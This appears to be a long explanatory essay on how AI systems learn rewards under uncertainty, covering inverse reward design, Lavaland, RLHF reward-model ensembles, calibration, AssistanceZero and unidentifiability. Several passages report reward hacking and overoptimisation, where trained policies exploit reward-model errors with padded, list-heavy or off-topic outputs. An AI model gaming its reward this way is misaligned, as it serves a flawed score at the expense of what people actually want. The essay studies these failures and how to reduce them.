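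The kitchen robot would be harder to correct if its designers had added a third reward function, under which curry is worth 0.85 and the owner approves 70% of the time. The posterior would settle on that function, and the robot would predict her approval rate accurately after 100 evenings and after 10,000. But it would still make stew every night, and to find the mistake it would have to record who was home.

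## What a settled belief says about situations it has no data on

The kitchen robot had plenty of data but no feature for who was home. A robot with the right features can still lack data on some of them, so it may be almost certain about every dish it has cooked and know nothing about a new ingredient.

### Uncertainty about a new dish

Suppose a dish's value to the owner is a weighted sum of the amounts of chilli, garlic and shellfish in it, so plain rice is worth 0. The robot starts with an independent normal belief about each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and learns from the owner's ratings of its cooking.

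After many evenings, its posterior has a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each weight and how the errors in each pair of weights go together. If φ is the list of ingredients in a new dish, then

variance of the dish's reward = φᵀ Σ φ

For a dish with only chilli and garlic, this is chilli² × the variance of the chilli weight, plus garlic² × the variance of the garlic weight, plus 2 × chilli × garlic × their covariance. The robot's uncertainty therefore depends on what is in the dish as well as on how much data it has.

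No dish so far has contained shellfish, so none of her ratings depended on the shellfish weight. The variance of that weight is still 1, and it would still be 1 after 10,000 evenings of dishes without shellfish.

Every dish so far has contained equal amounts of chilli and garlic, so the robot has learned only that their weights add up to 1.2. Her ratings fit weights of 1.2 and 0 as well as they fit −1.8 and 3. Given its prior, the robot expects each weight to be 0.6, with a variance of 0.5. The covariance is −0.5, because if one weight is higher than expected, the other must be lower by the same amount.

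| Dish | Chilli | Garlic | Shellfish | Expected reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual curry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Prawn curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Chilli noodles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Extra-hot noodles | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Under the break-even rule, the robot should defer to a noisily rational human with β = 0.25 when the variance is more than half the expected reward. It therefore serves the usual curry without asking and lets her decide about the other three dishes. An exact Bayesian agent with the right features and a broad prior becomes cautious again when it meets something new, no matter how settled its belief about familiar things is.

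### How the caution can fail to return

If the robot has no feature for shellfish, prawn curry looks the same to it as the usual curry, with a variance of 0. Adding the feature later restores the uncertainty, but only if the robot also reinterprets its old data.

The prior can also make the robot confident without evidence. Suppose the designers assumed that garlic hardly matters and gave its weight a prior variance of 0.01. The robot then credits almost all of the 1.2 to chilli. It expects chilli noodles to be worth 1.19, with a variance of 0.01, and serves them without asking. If she only ever liked the garlic, the noodles are worth nothing to her. The robot cannot discover the mistake from her ratings of the usual curry, because they fit both priors equally well.

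A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the weights has no variance to indicate how uncertain it is. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who have scaled reward learning to real uses, such as route planning in Google Maps, have generally kept only a point estimate. Approximating the posterior can also lose much of the uncertainty. In 100 small simulated grids, the 90% intervals from an earlier fast method contained the true reward for only 52% of squares, while those from Bajgar and colleagues' method contained it for 90%.

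Finally, a robot with an accurate posterior may still plan using the average reward, as the robot with the letters did. If it can't reach the owner, it is indifferent between prawn curry and the usual curry, even though the prawn curry might make her ill.

### A reward function as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function while testing a robot in a few environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment contains only dirt, grass and gold, but the robot later works somewhere with lava.

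They call the reward function that Alice writes a proxy. They assume that she is more likely to write a given proxy if it makes the robot behave well in the training environment, as judged by her true reward function. This is the noisily rational human again, choosing a reward function instead of a drink:

P(proxy | true reward function) ∝ exp(α × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

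Here α is Alice's skill as a designer. To turn this into a posterior, the robot has to work out, for each candidate true reward function, how well every other proxy she could have written would have done. Solving a planning problem for each proxy is impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In one, the robot considers only a random sample of proxies. In the other, it compares the behaviour her proxy produces in training with all possible routes through the training environment. This amounts to doing ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour α times.

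No route in the training environment touches lava, so lava's weight has no effect on how well any proxy does there. The robot's posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior. If Alice's proxy gives lava a 0, the robot treats the 0 as a value she never had reason to check.

### What uncertainty does and what risk aversion does

Suppose the direct route to the gold crosses one square of lava. The direct route is worth 5 plus the weight of lava, and a detour is worth 4. The robot's belief about lava's weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the lowest weight it considers is −2.

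| | Plans on the average reward | Plans for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that lava is worth 0 | Crosses (5 against 4) | Crosses (5 against 4) |
| Unsure about lava | Crosses (5 against 4) | Takes the detour (3 against 4) |

So the robot avoids the lava only if it is both unsure and risk-averse. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a robot maximising expected reward would do little more than follow the literal proxy, because it has no more reason to expect a catastrophe than to expect a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

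An uncertain robot has a reason to ask even if it isn't risk-averse. If it could check with Alice before crossing, her answer would raise its expected reward by 0.083, so it would ask if doing so reduced its reward by less than that. Taking the detour without asking lowers its expected reward by 1, which only risk aversion justifies.

A different prior could also make the robot take the detour, even if it plans on averages. If the robot gave a 5% chance to lava being worth −50, and lava were otherwise worth 0 on average, the direct route would be worth 2.5, less than the detour. The prior would have to be lopsided, since equal chances of equally large losses and gains cancel out. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that risk aversion is a way to build in the possibility of catastrophe without specifying such a prior exactly.

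The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* samples reward functions from its posterior and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. Alice's choice of proxy shows only how much better one route is than another, so adding a constant to a reward function fits her choice equally well. These constants don't affect how a robot ranks routes by average reward, but they can change which reward function looks worst. Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at risk-averse planning failed for this reason.

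The remedy is to choose a reference point that has the same value under every reward function. The lava example did this by fixing the detour at 4. When the robot is very unsure, it falls back on the reference point. It tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting square, whereas if the reference is the average behaviour in training, it tries to do something similar in the new environment. The second choice worked best in the experiments, where the new maps resembled the training maps. The designer has to decide what a cautious robot does, because the posterior does not determine it.

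### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared robots that used inverse reward design with a robot that maximised the proxy literally, and measured how often each robot's route touched lava.

| Condition | What the robot observes | How the proxy can mislead it |
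|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for lava | Alice fitted the proxy to examples of dirt, grass and the target only |
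| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and the target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

The side-effects condition matches the shellfish, and the reward-hacking condition matches the chilli and garlic. In the last two conditions, the proxy was based on values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both of the simpler conditions. It worked about as well on raw observations, even though nobody had told that robot that lava existed. Reward functions that happened to penalise lava's unfamiliar readings fitted Alice's proxy as well as any others, and the robot planned for the worst of them. All the robots did much worse with classifier features. A map with several lava squares had a good chance of containing at least one that the classifier mistook for the target, and classifying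 the terrain first also made it harder for the robot to infer what it was unsure about.

All the robots that used inverse reward design also planned for the worst case, so this comparison does not measure how much each contributed. In a side experiment, taking the worst case separately for each square worked better than taking it once for the whole route. For any given terrain, a small sample of reward functions will usually include one that gives it a low value, but the sample may not include one that gives every terrain a low value.

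In 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues varied the planner while keeping the posterior the same. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. With a nearly exact posterior, a robot that planned for the average reward scored 75.4, and one that planned for the worst tenth of cases scored 75.8. In that worst tenth, risk aversion raised the expected score only from 59.9 to 62.1. The grids had no lava, and their rewards came from a bell curve, so this is weak evidence about environments with rare disasters.

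In the same experiment, a risk-averse robot would have rejected the best policy under the true reward function. That policy scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases because it did not avoid squares the robot knew little about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants, so they would not expect the method to work.

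### Asking the designer

A robot that can identify what its designer never tested can ask her about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right training flight, a $7 nonstop. She never penalises overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one during training, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

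Inverse reward design alone would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights. In the active version, the assistant asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to pick an $8 daytime flight and another that would lead it to pick a $6 overnight one. By choosing the first, she shows that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best on offer. The assistant picks each question based on how much it expects to learn from her answer.

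Mindermann and colleagues tested this by having simulated designers answer 20 questions about flights or about a grid with hot and cold objects, then measuring how much reward the learned function lost in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to smaller losses than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the questions actively reduced the losses further. But when the true reward function was nonlinear and the learner assumed it was linear, the posterior narrowed while the losses stayed high.

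The method's questions can only cover features that the training environment contains. Alice's training list had to include overnight flights for the assistant to learn about them, even though the assistant never needed to book one. If a feature such as lava is missing, no question about that environment can reveal the feature's weight.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) therefore let the robot propose new environments. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments she has seen so far. The robot updates its posterior, searches a large set of simulated environments for the one from which it would learn most about the true reward function, and shows her how it would behave there. She then revises her reward function.

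They tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane, with a reward function of six features. With simulated designers, the car's proposals led to better driving in new environments than random choices or the most crowded roads did. One useful proposal was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward function caused a crash.

They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After four rounds of design, the experts' reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when the car had chosen the environments. A designer who checked only the seven rules for counting violations would have missed some of the proposals that the experts rated as the clearest failures, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision.

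This makes the robot's uncertainty useful before deployment, when a mistake does little harm. But the robot can propose only environments that the simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if deployment differs drastically from the development set, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a related method that reduces the designer's work. The designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them by treating each one as evidence about the true reward.

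### How far a learned reward carries over

Even with the right features, a reward function learned in one environment may fail in another where the same actions have different effects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of human behaviour, data from one environment cannot guarantee the best behaviour in a different one. Watching people in several environments can help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward function, acting in sufficiently different environments, provide enough information to learn a reward function that works in any new environment. Its condition for a single expert covers only small changes to the environment.

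For linear reward functions, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves an upper limit on the loss in a new environment. The limit has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from any weight (such as the shellfish weight) or combination of weights that affects behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments, and more demonstrations in the training environments do not reduce it.

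The learner in that paper chooses where to watch the expert next, favouring environments where it would learn the most. In one test with 100 mazes, a learner that chose this way from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

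In another test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a varied set of 10 environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. Its largest loss was about 0.13 on average, compared with 0.20 for a learner that took the environments in turn and 0.24 for one that stayed in a single environment. Each learner kept only one estimate of the reward function for use in new environments. The learner could use its own calculations to identify the combinations of weights it had no data on, but it optimised its estimate in the new environments without checking whether those environments depended on them.

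## Confidence in trained reward models and assistants

Language models, too, usually learn from human feedback through a single estimate of the reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response. Then they train a policy, the model that writes the responses, to get high scores.

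The reward model represents people as noisily rational with skill 1. If it scores two responses 3 and 2, it predicts that people will prefer the first 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. This produces a single maximum-likelihood estimate, like the one Milli and colleagues studied, rather than a posterior distribution over rewards.

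The predicted probability cannot replace a posterior because it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If two responses both score 2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 50%. The training data could have included thousands of similar comparisons showing that people like them equally, or nothing similar.

The reward model scores a clarifying question like any other response, and the exchange usually ends there, so the policy trained on these scores gets no credit for what it could have done with the answer. *AssistanceZero* points out that training a model to produce highly rated single responses discourages it from asking questions or hedging. The policy may still ask questions if annotators happened to like them and scored them well, but how often it asks need not depend on uncertainty about what the user wants.

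### Approximating a posterior

Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for a network with billions of weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the most common approximations.

The most popular method is an ensemble. Researchers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then use the average of their scores as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. To save computing power, the members can share one language model and differ only in a small network on top, called a head, or in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one model did about as well as three complete reward models.

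An ensemble would work well for the cooking robot if each member started with a different random weight for shellfish. No rating would change those weights, so the members would keep disagreeing about prawn curry. Members that start from the same pretrained language model may disagree too little. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its heads with a penalty for moving far from their random starting points.

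A Bayesian last layer uses almost the same formula as the cooking robot. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The uncertainty about the score is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H starts from the prior and grows with every comparison, according to how the two embeddings differ. H⁻¹ takes the place of the covariance matrix Σ, and z takes the place of the list of ingredients. If the training pairs never differed in some respect, the weight for it stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. But the method treats the embedding itself as certain. If prawn curry and the usual curry have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same uncertainty.

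*RewardUQ* uses a simplified H that depends only on which pairs people compared, not on which response they chose. Each comparison can therefore only shrink the uncertainty, and contradictory answers shrink it as much as consistent ones.

Another approach trains the network to output a variance along with each score. The variance mostly represents disagreement between people, which more comparisons would measure better but not reduce. It is also hard to learn from comparisons alone, because different combinations of score and variance can fit the same data. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, the scores could differ by 0.4 with no noise, or by 1 with noise whose standard deviation is about 3.6. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that the learned variance stayed strongly correlated with the score until the training data included some coarse extra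 labels to tell the two apart.

### Using the uncertainty

Representing uncertainty does not make a policy cautious if it still maximises the average score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more conservative rules. One subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and the other uses the lowest score that any member gives. Suppose five reward models score three summaries:

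| Summary | Scores | Average | Average minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Off-topic | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Padded | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Between the plain summary and the off-topic one, averaging picks the off-topic one and both conservative rules pick the plain one. If all five models wrongly reward length, every rule picks the padded summary, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

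A system can also abstain by leaving responses with uncertain scores out of the policy's training, or developers can ask annotators to label the comparisons on which the ensemble disagrees most. Asking annotators is close to what the theory describes, but it happens during training, and the finished policy doesn't consult the ensemble before answering a user.

### The ensembles of 2023

Coste and colleagues wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which the score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the comparisons for training much smaller reward models. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most ensembles of the smaller reward models had five members.

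In one set of tests, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over single models, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when labels were noisy. When the policy was trained by reinforcement learning instead, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for straying from the original policy eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the responses noticeably worse.

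Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human labels for two of its three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

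Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may have inflated all three figures. When a separate language model was the judge, it rated responses as worse after further training in more cases.

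But even ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared some errors. After a dialogue assistant trained on an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy trained for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it trained for factual accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training moves responses into regions where all the ensemble's members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. An exact Bayesian agent with a broad prior would become uncertain again there. An ensemble can instead give a score with high confidence, and training pushes the policy toward high scores.

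### Confidence outside the training data

More recent work measures the uncertainty directly. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people choose that response about 80% of the time. *RewardUQ* trained models on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on comparisons from a different collection. It used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though only up to 4 billion for the two most demanding methods.

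No method was consistently best. Methods that keep the language model fixed worked much better when the model had already been fine-tuned to score responses, which was not the case in most earlier studies. In the two models examined most closely, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The paper also ranks methods by how often they are confidently right rather than confidently wrong. Larger models brought diminishing gains on this measure, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. The calibration plots complicate that explanation, because smaller models made fewer confident predictions but were slightly overconfident in the ones they made.

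This test uses new data, but it is fairly easy because the responses were not selected for scoring highly on the reward model being tested, as they would be in policy training. *RewardUQ* did not train policies, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty would persist under that selection.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses held-out examples to set the width of its uncertainty intervals. Suppose the target is 90% coverage and there are 999 examples with known rewards. For each example, the method finds the smallest width setting whose interval contains the reward. It then uses the 900th smallest of these settings for new responses. The resulting intervals should contain the reward for about 90% of new responses if those responses resemble the held-out ones, but a policy that has learned to seek high scores may write responses that differ from them.

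Process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished piece of reasoning will lead to a correct answer, show the same difficulty. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they consistently overestimated this chance, especially when a weaker model was doing the reasoning. Fine-tuning them to predict success rates removed most of the bias, but the existing correction methods the paper tested did poorly on contest problems unlike their training data. Since these models predict correctness rather than what people want, the results are indirect evidence about learned preferences.

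The approximation also matters in robotics-style tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared five methods in simulated control tasks, and two were better calibrated than the rest.

### A pessimistic score

Developers can also build pessimism into the score instead of measuring uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, a base policy writes 64 responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that response's score relative to that of a reference response, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human choices. A response keeps a high score only if lowering it would make those predictions worse.

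They tested this by training a small 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Reward model | With a penalty for straying from the original policy | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

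The pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, which the ordinary one needed. The policy trained on the pessimistic score moved far from the original without its summaries getting worse, so distance from the original policy is a crude measure of how uncertain a reward is. But 40.8% is hardly better than 40.2%. The clearest benefit of the pessimistic score was preventing the collapse to 7.2%, which the ordinary penalty also prevented.

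Xu and colleagues also proved that their method does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward function. If a reward model cannot represent what people dislike about a response, it has the same problem as the robot with no feature for nuts.

Caution also fades in the proof, where pessimism counts for less as feedback accumulates. This happens because the weight on fitting the human choices grows in proportion to the square root of their number. The experiments kept this weight fixed, so they don't show the effect.

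A pessimistic reward model still gives each response a single score. A policy that maximises this score will avoid responses the data do not support, much as the robots in Lavaland avoided unfamiliar terrain, but the score gives it no reason to find out whether the user would have liked them.

### An assistant that predicts the goal

*AssistanceZero* comes much closer to the theory. Its assistant helps a person build a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks without seeing the plan. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict the person's next action and the probability of each block type at every position. The assistant then simulates many possible sequences of moves and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

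A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block has a 70% chance of belonging somewhere, placing it there has an immediate expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant has a reason to leave the space empty. The simulations also update the goal prediction after each move, so the assistant can recognise when it would be better to wait and see what the person does. It cannot ask her anything, because it can only move, place a block, break one or do nothing.

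Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Its inaction came from not having learned what the person wanted, even by watching her build, though it resembled caution. The best-tuned version built only 7% of the house, while *AssistanceZero* built 27% with the same simulated person.

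The assistant's performance also depended on the simulated person it was trained with. Models that assumed people pursue their goal nearly optimally predicted real players badly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. An assistant trained with one of these saved the simulated builder about 65 of 245 actions, compared with about 4 for an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper.

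Human participants rated the *AssistanceZero* assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

The assistant's goal predictions tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently in training. Adding a penalty for changing predictions too much raised its share of the building from 18% to 25%, though the margins of error overlap. The experiments did not measure whether its probabilities were accurate as a house took shape, how fast they narrowed, or whether it became less willing to wait.

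The evidence on correction is also informal. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Participants praised its ability to respond to corrections, but nobody compared early corrections with late ones. To test for fading caution, researchers could make the same correction at different stages of building a house and record how much the predicted probabilities changed.

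### Correction and clarifying questions

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* compares corrections at different levels of confidence, but only by calculation, with no trained assistant or human participants. In its block-building example, the builder could not correct a standard robot that was too sure of the wrong shape, but she could correct one that treated her moves as deliberate signals.

The paper argues that people have more control when the robot reads their moves as signals, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This claim needs testing with people who aren't trying to signal anything, because the robot could mistake an ordinary move for a signal and finish the wrong shape.

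Language models can learn when to ask without any belief about the reward. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) fine-tuned one to choose between acting and deferring to an overseer, using rewards that penalised safety violations and unnecessary oversight. *AssistanceZero* suggests training chatbots in assistance games, with tasks too complex to describe in one or two messages. The chatbots would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the answers would help them earn more reward later in the conversation. This is a proposal for future work, and the paper's own assistant never had to choose whether to ask a question.

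These studies show that learned reward models can be confidently wrong, but none of them tests the theory's central prediction that a trained system asks or defers less as it receives more feedback about what someone wants.

To test this, researchers could give copies of the same assistant 5, 50 or 500 pieces of feedback from one person, then give every copy some tasks that depend on preferences the feedback covered and some that depend on preferences it did not. If copies with more feedback asked fewer questions on the first kind of task, they might simply have learned the person's tastes, so counting questions over time would not be enough. If they also asked fewer on the second kind, they would have become more confident about preferences they had no feedback on.

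## When feedback can never settle the reward

Later feedback may settle some doubts about a reward, but others survive any amount of feedback of a given kind. Suppose a café's soup of the day is mushroom half the time and fish the other half, and customers find out which only when it arrives. One regular orders the soup 82% of the time and otherwise has toast, which is worth 1 to her. If she is noisily rational with skill 1, the soup must be worth 2.5 to her on average. A robot that sees only her orders is considering two reward functions, one in which mushroom soup is worth 10 and fish soup −5, and one in which the values are swapped. Her orders are equally likely under both, so if the robot starts with even odds, it still has even odds after 10,000 lunches.

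A reward function is *unidentifiable* from a kind of feedback when other reward functions fit all possible feedback of that kind equally well. Agents in earlier examples lost their caution as their posteriors narrowed. This robot's posterior never narrows, so unidentifiability seems to be a way to keep an agent cautious permanently.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a person's observed behaviour optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the function that gives 0 to everything, because any behaviour is optimal under that function.

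Some of the differences between these functions are only a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change what an optimal person does in any environment. Other differences are real but don't affect the observed behavior. In their example, someone always takes the shortest path to one square of a grid. She may care only about that square, or she may also like another square on the way, though slightly less.

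Ng, Harada and Russell studied a less obvious change, potential shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. The garden rewards from earlier, 990 for entering and −1,000 for leaving one step later, are an example. There γ is 0.99, and the potential is 1,000 in the garden and 0 elsewhere. The extra rewards work like a loan that the person repays with interest, so they give her no reason to go in or stay out. Along any route, they cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route from there. The 1999 paper proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change is sure to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

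Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much remains open when a person is noisily rational and the learner knows exactly how she behaves in one environment. Take a building with 12 rooms and 4 possible moves in each. Its reward function has 48 numbers, one for each move in each room. Her behaviour shows how much better each move is than the others in the same room, which fixes 36 of them. The other 12 depend on how good it is overall to be in each room, v(s), and the learner can choose these values freely. For any choice, exactly one reward function fits:

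reward of a move = β × log(probability that she makes it) + v(room she leaves) − γ × (average v of the rooms it leads to)

Here β measures how noisy her choices are. She may like a move for its own sake or for where it leads, and her behaviour in one environment is not enough to tell these reasons apart.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much the common kinds of feedback can reveal about a reward. It assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the person produces the feedback.

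| Feedback | What no amount of it can settle |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes, and rewards she can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping that changes every episode's total equally, and rewards she can never reach |
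| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments nearly everything except their order |

A robot can learn more about the reward from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones, because how often a person makes mistakes depends on how much more she values one option. If someone with skill 1 picks coffee over tea 73% of the time, coffee is worth 1 more to her. If she never makes mistakes, she picks coffee every time, whether it is worth 0.1 more or 100 more. So a robot that knows only that she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water cannot tell whether she would prefer tea for certain or an even chance of coffee or water. However, noise helps only if her mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend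 heavily on this assumption.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each settles something the other leaves open. The regular's orders will never show which soup she likes, but asking her to compare mushroom with fish would.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how a person turns her goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. A learner that sees only the behaviour has to infer both. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

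For example, someone who always drinks coffee may love it and choose well, hate it and choose as badly as possible, or care about nothing and drink it out of habit.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning "loves coffee and chooses well" into "hates coffee and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Crude explanations like these are also among the simplest. An account that most people would accept is probably more complex, because it has to specify every bias, including details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for wine, and why the same number sways her more when she buys chocolate.

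They prove the result about reversed goals for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that designers will have to build some of these into a learner. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a similar point about single choices. The record of a choice looks the same whether someone made it out of deep conviction, on a whim, or to fit in.

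A robot that assumes its owner is noisily rational has no doubt of this kind, because its designers built in an answer, which may be right or wrong. Suppose instead that the household robot assigns a 5% chance to its owner being contrary, meaning that she orders the drink she likes less four mornings in five. It starts with even odds on whether she prefers coffee or tea. If she keeps ordering coffee four mornings in five, its confidence that she prefers coffee rises to 95% and stays there.

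### When more environments help

If the learner knows how someone chooses, watching her in several environments can settle much more about her reward. In Amin and Singh's grid, the learner can add walls. Suppose she heads for the second square when it is at most 4 steps away and the first is at least 11. The learner then knows that she likes both squares and can use the distances to compare their values.

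Amin and Singh also proved how much of the reward this method can recover under ideal conditions. They assumed that the reward depends only on the situation, that the person behaves optimally, and that the learner can build any environment and see everything she would do in it. The learner first offers her choices between situations to find the best and the worst. It then has her choose between each remaining situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If she is indifferent between the kitchen and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best room and a 30% chance of the worst, the kitchen is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst room to 1 for the best.

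One environment can test many situations at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The learner can determine the reward function to any precision, except for its units. This fails if the person is indifferent to everything, because she might then behave like someone with any other reward function.

Amin and Singh call this much control over the environment unrealistic. In their simulations, the learner could change a 10 × 10 grid only by building walls, and the best square was worth 10. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, even for the best standard method they tried.

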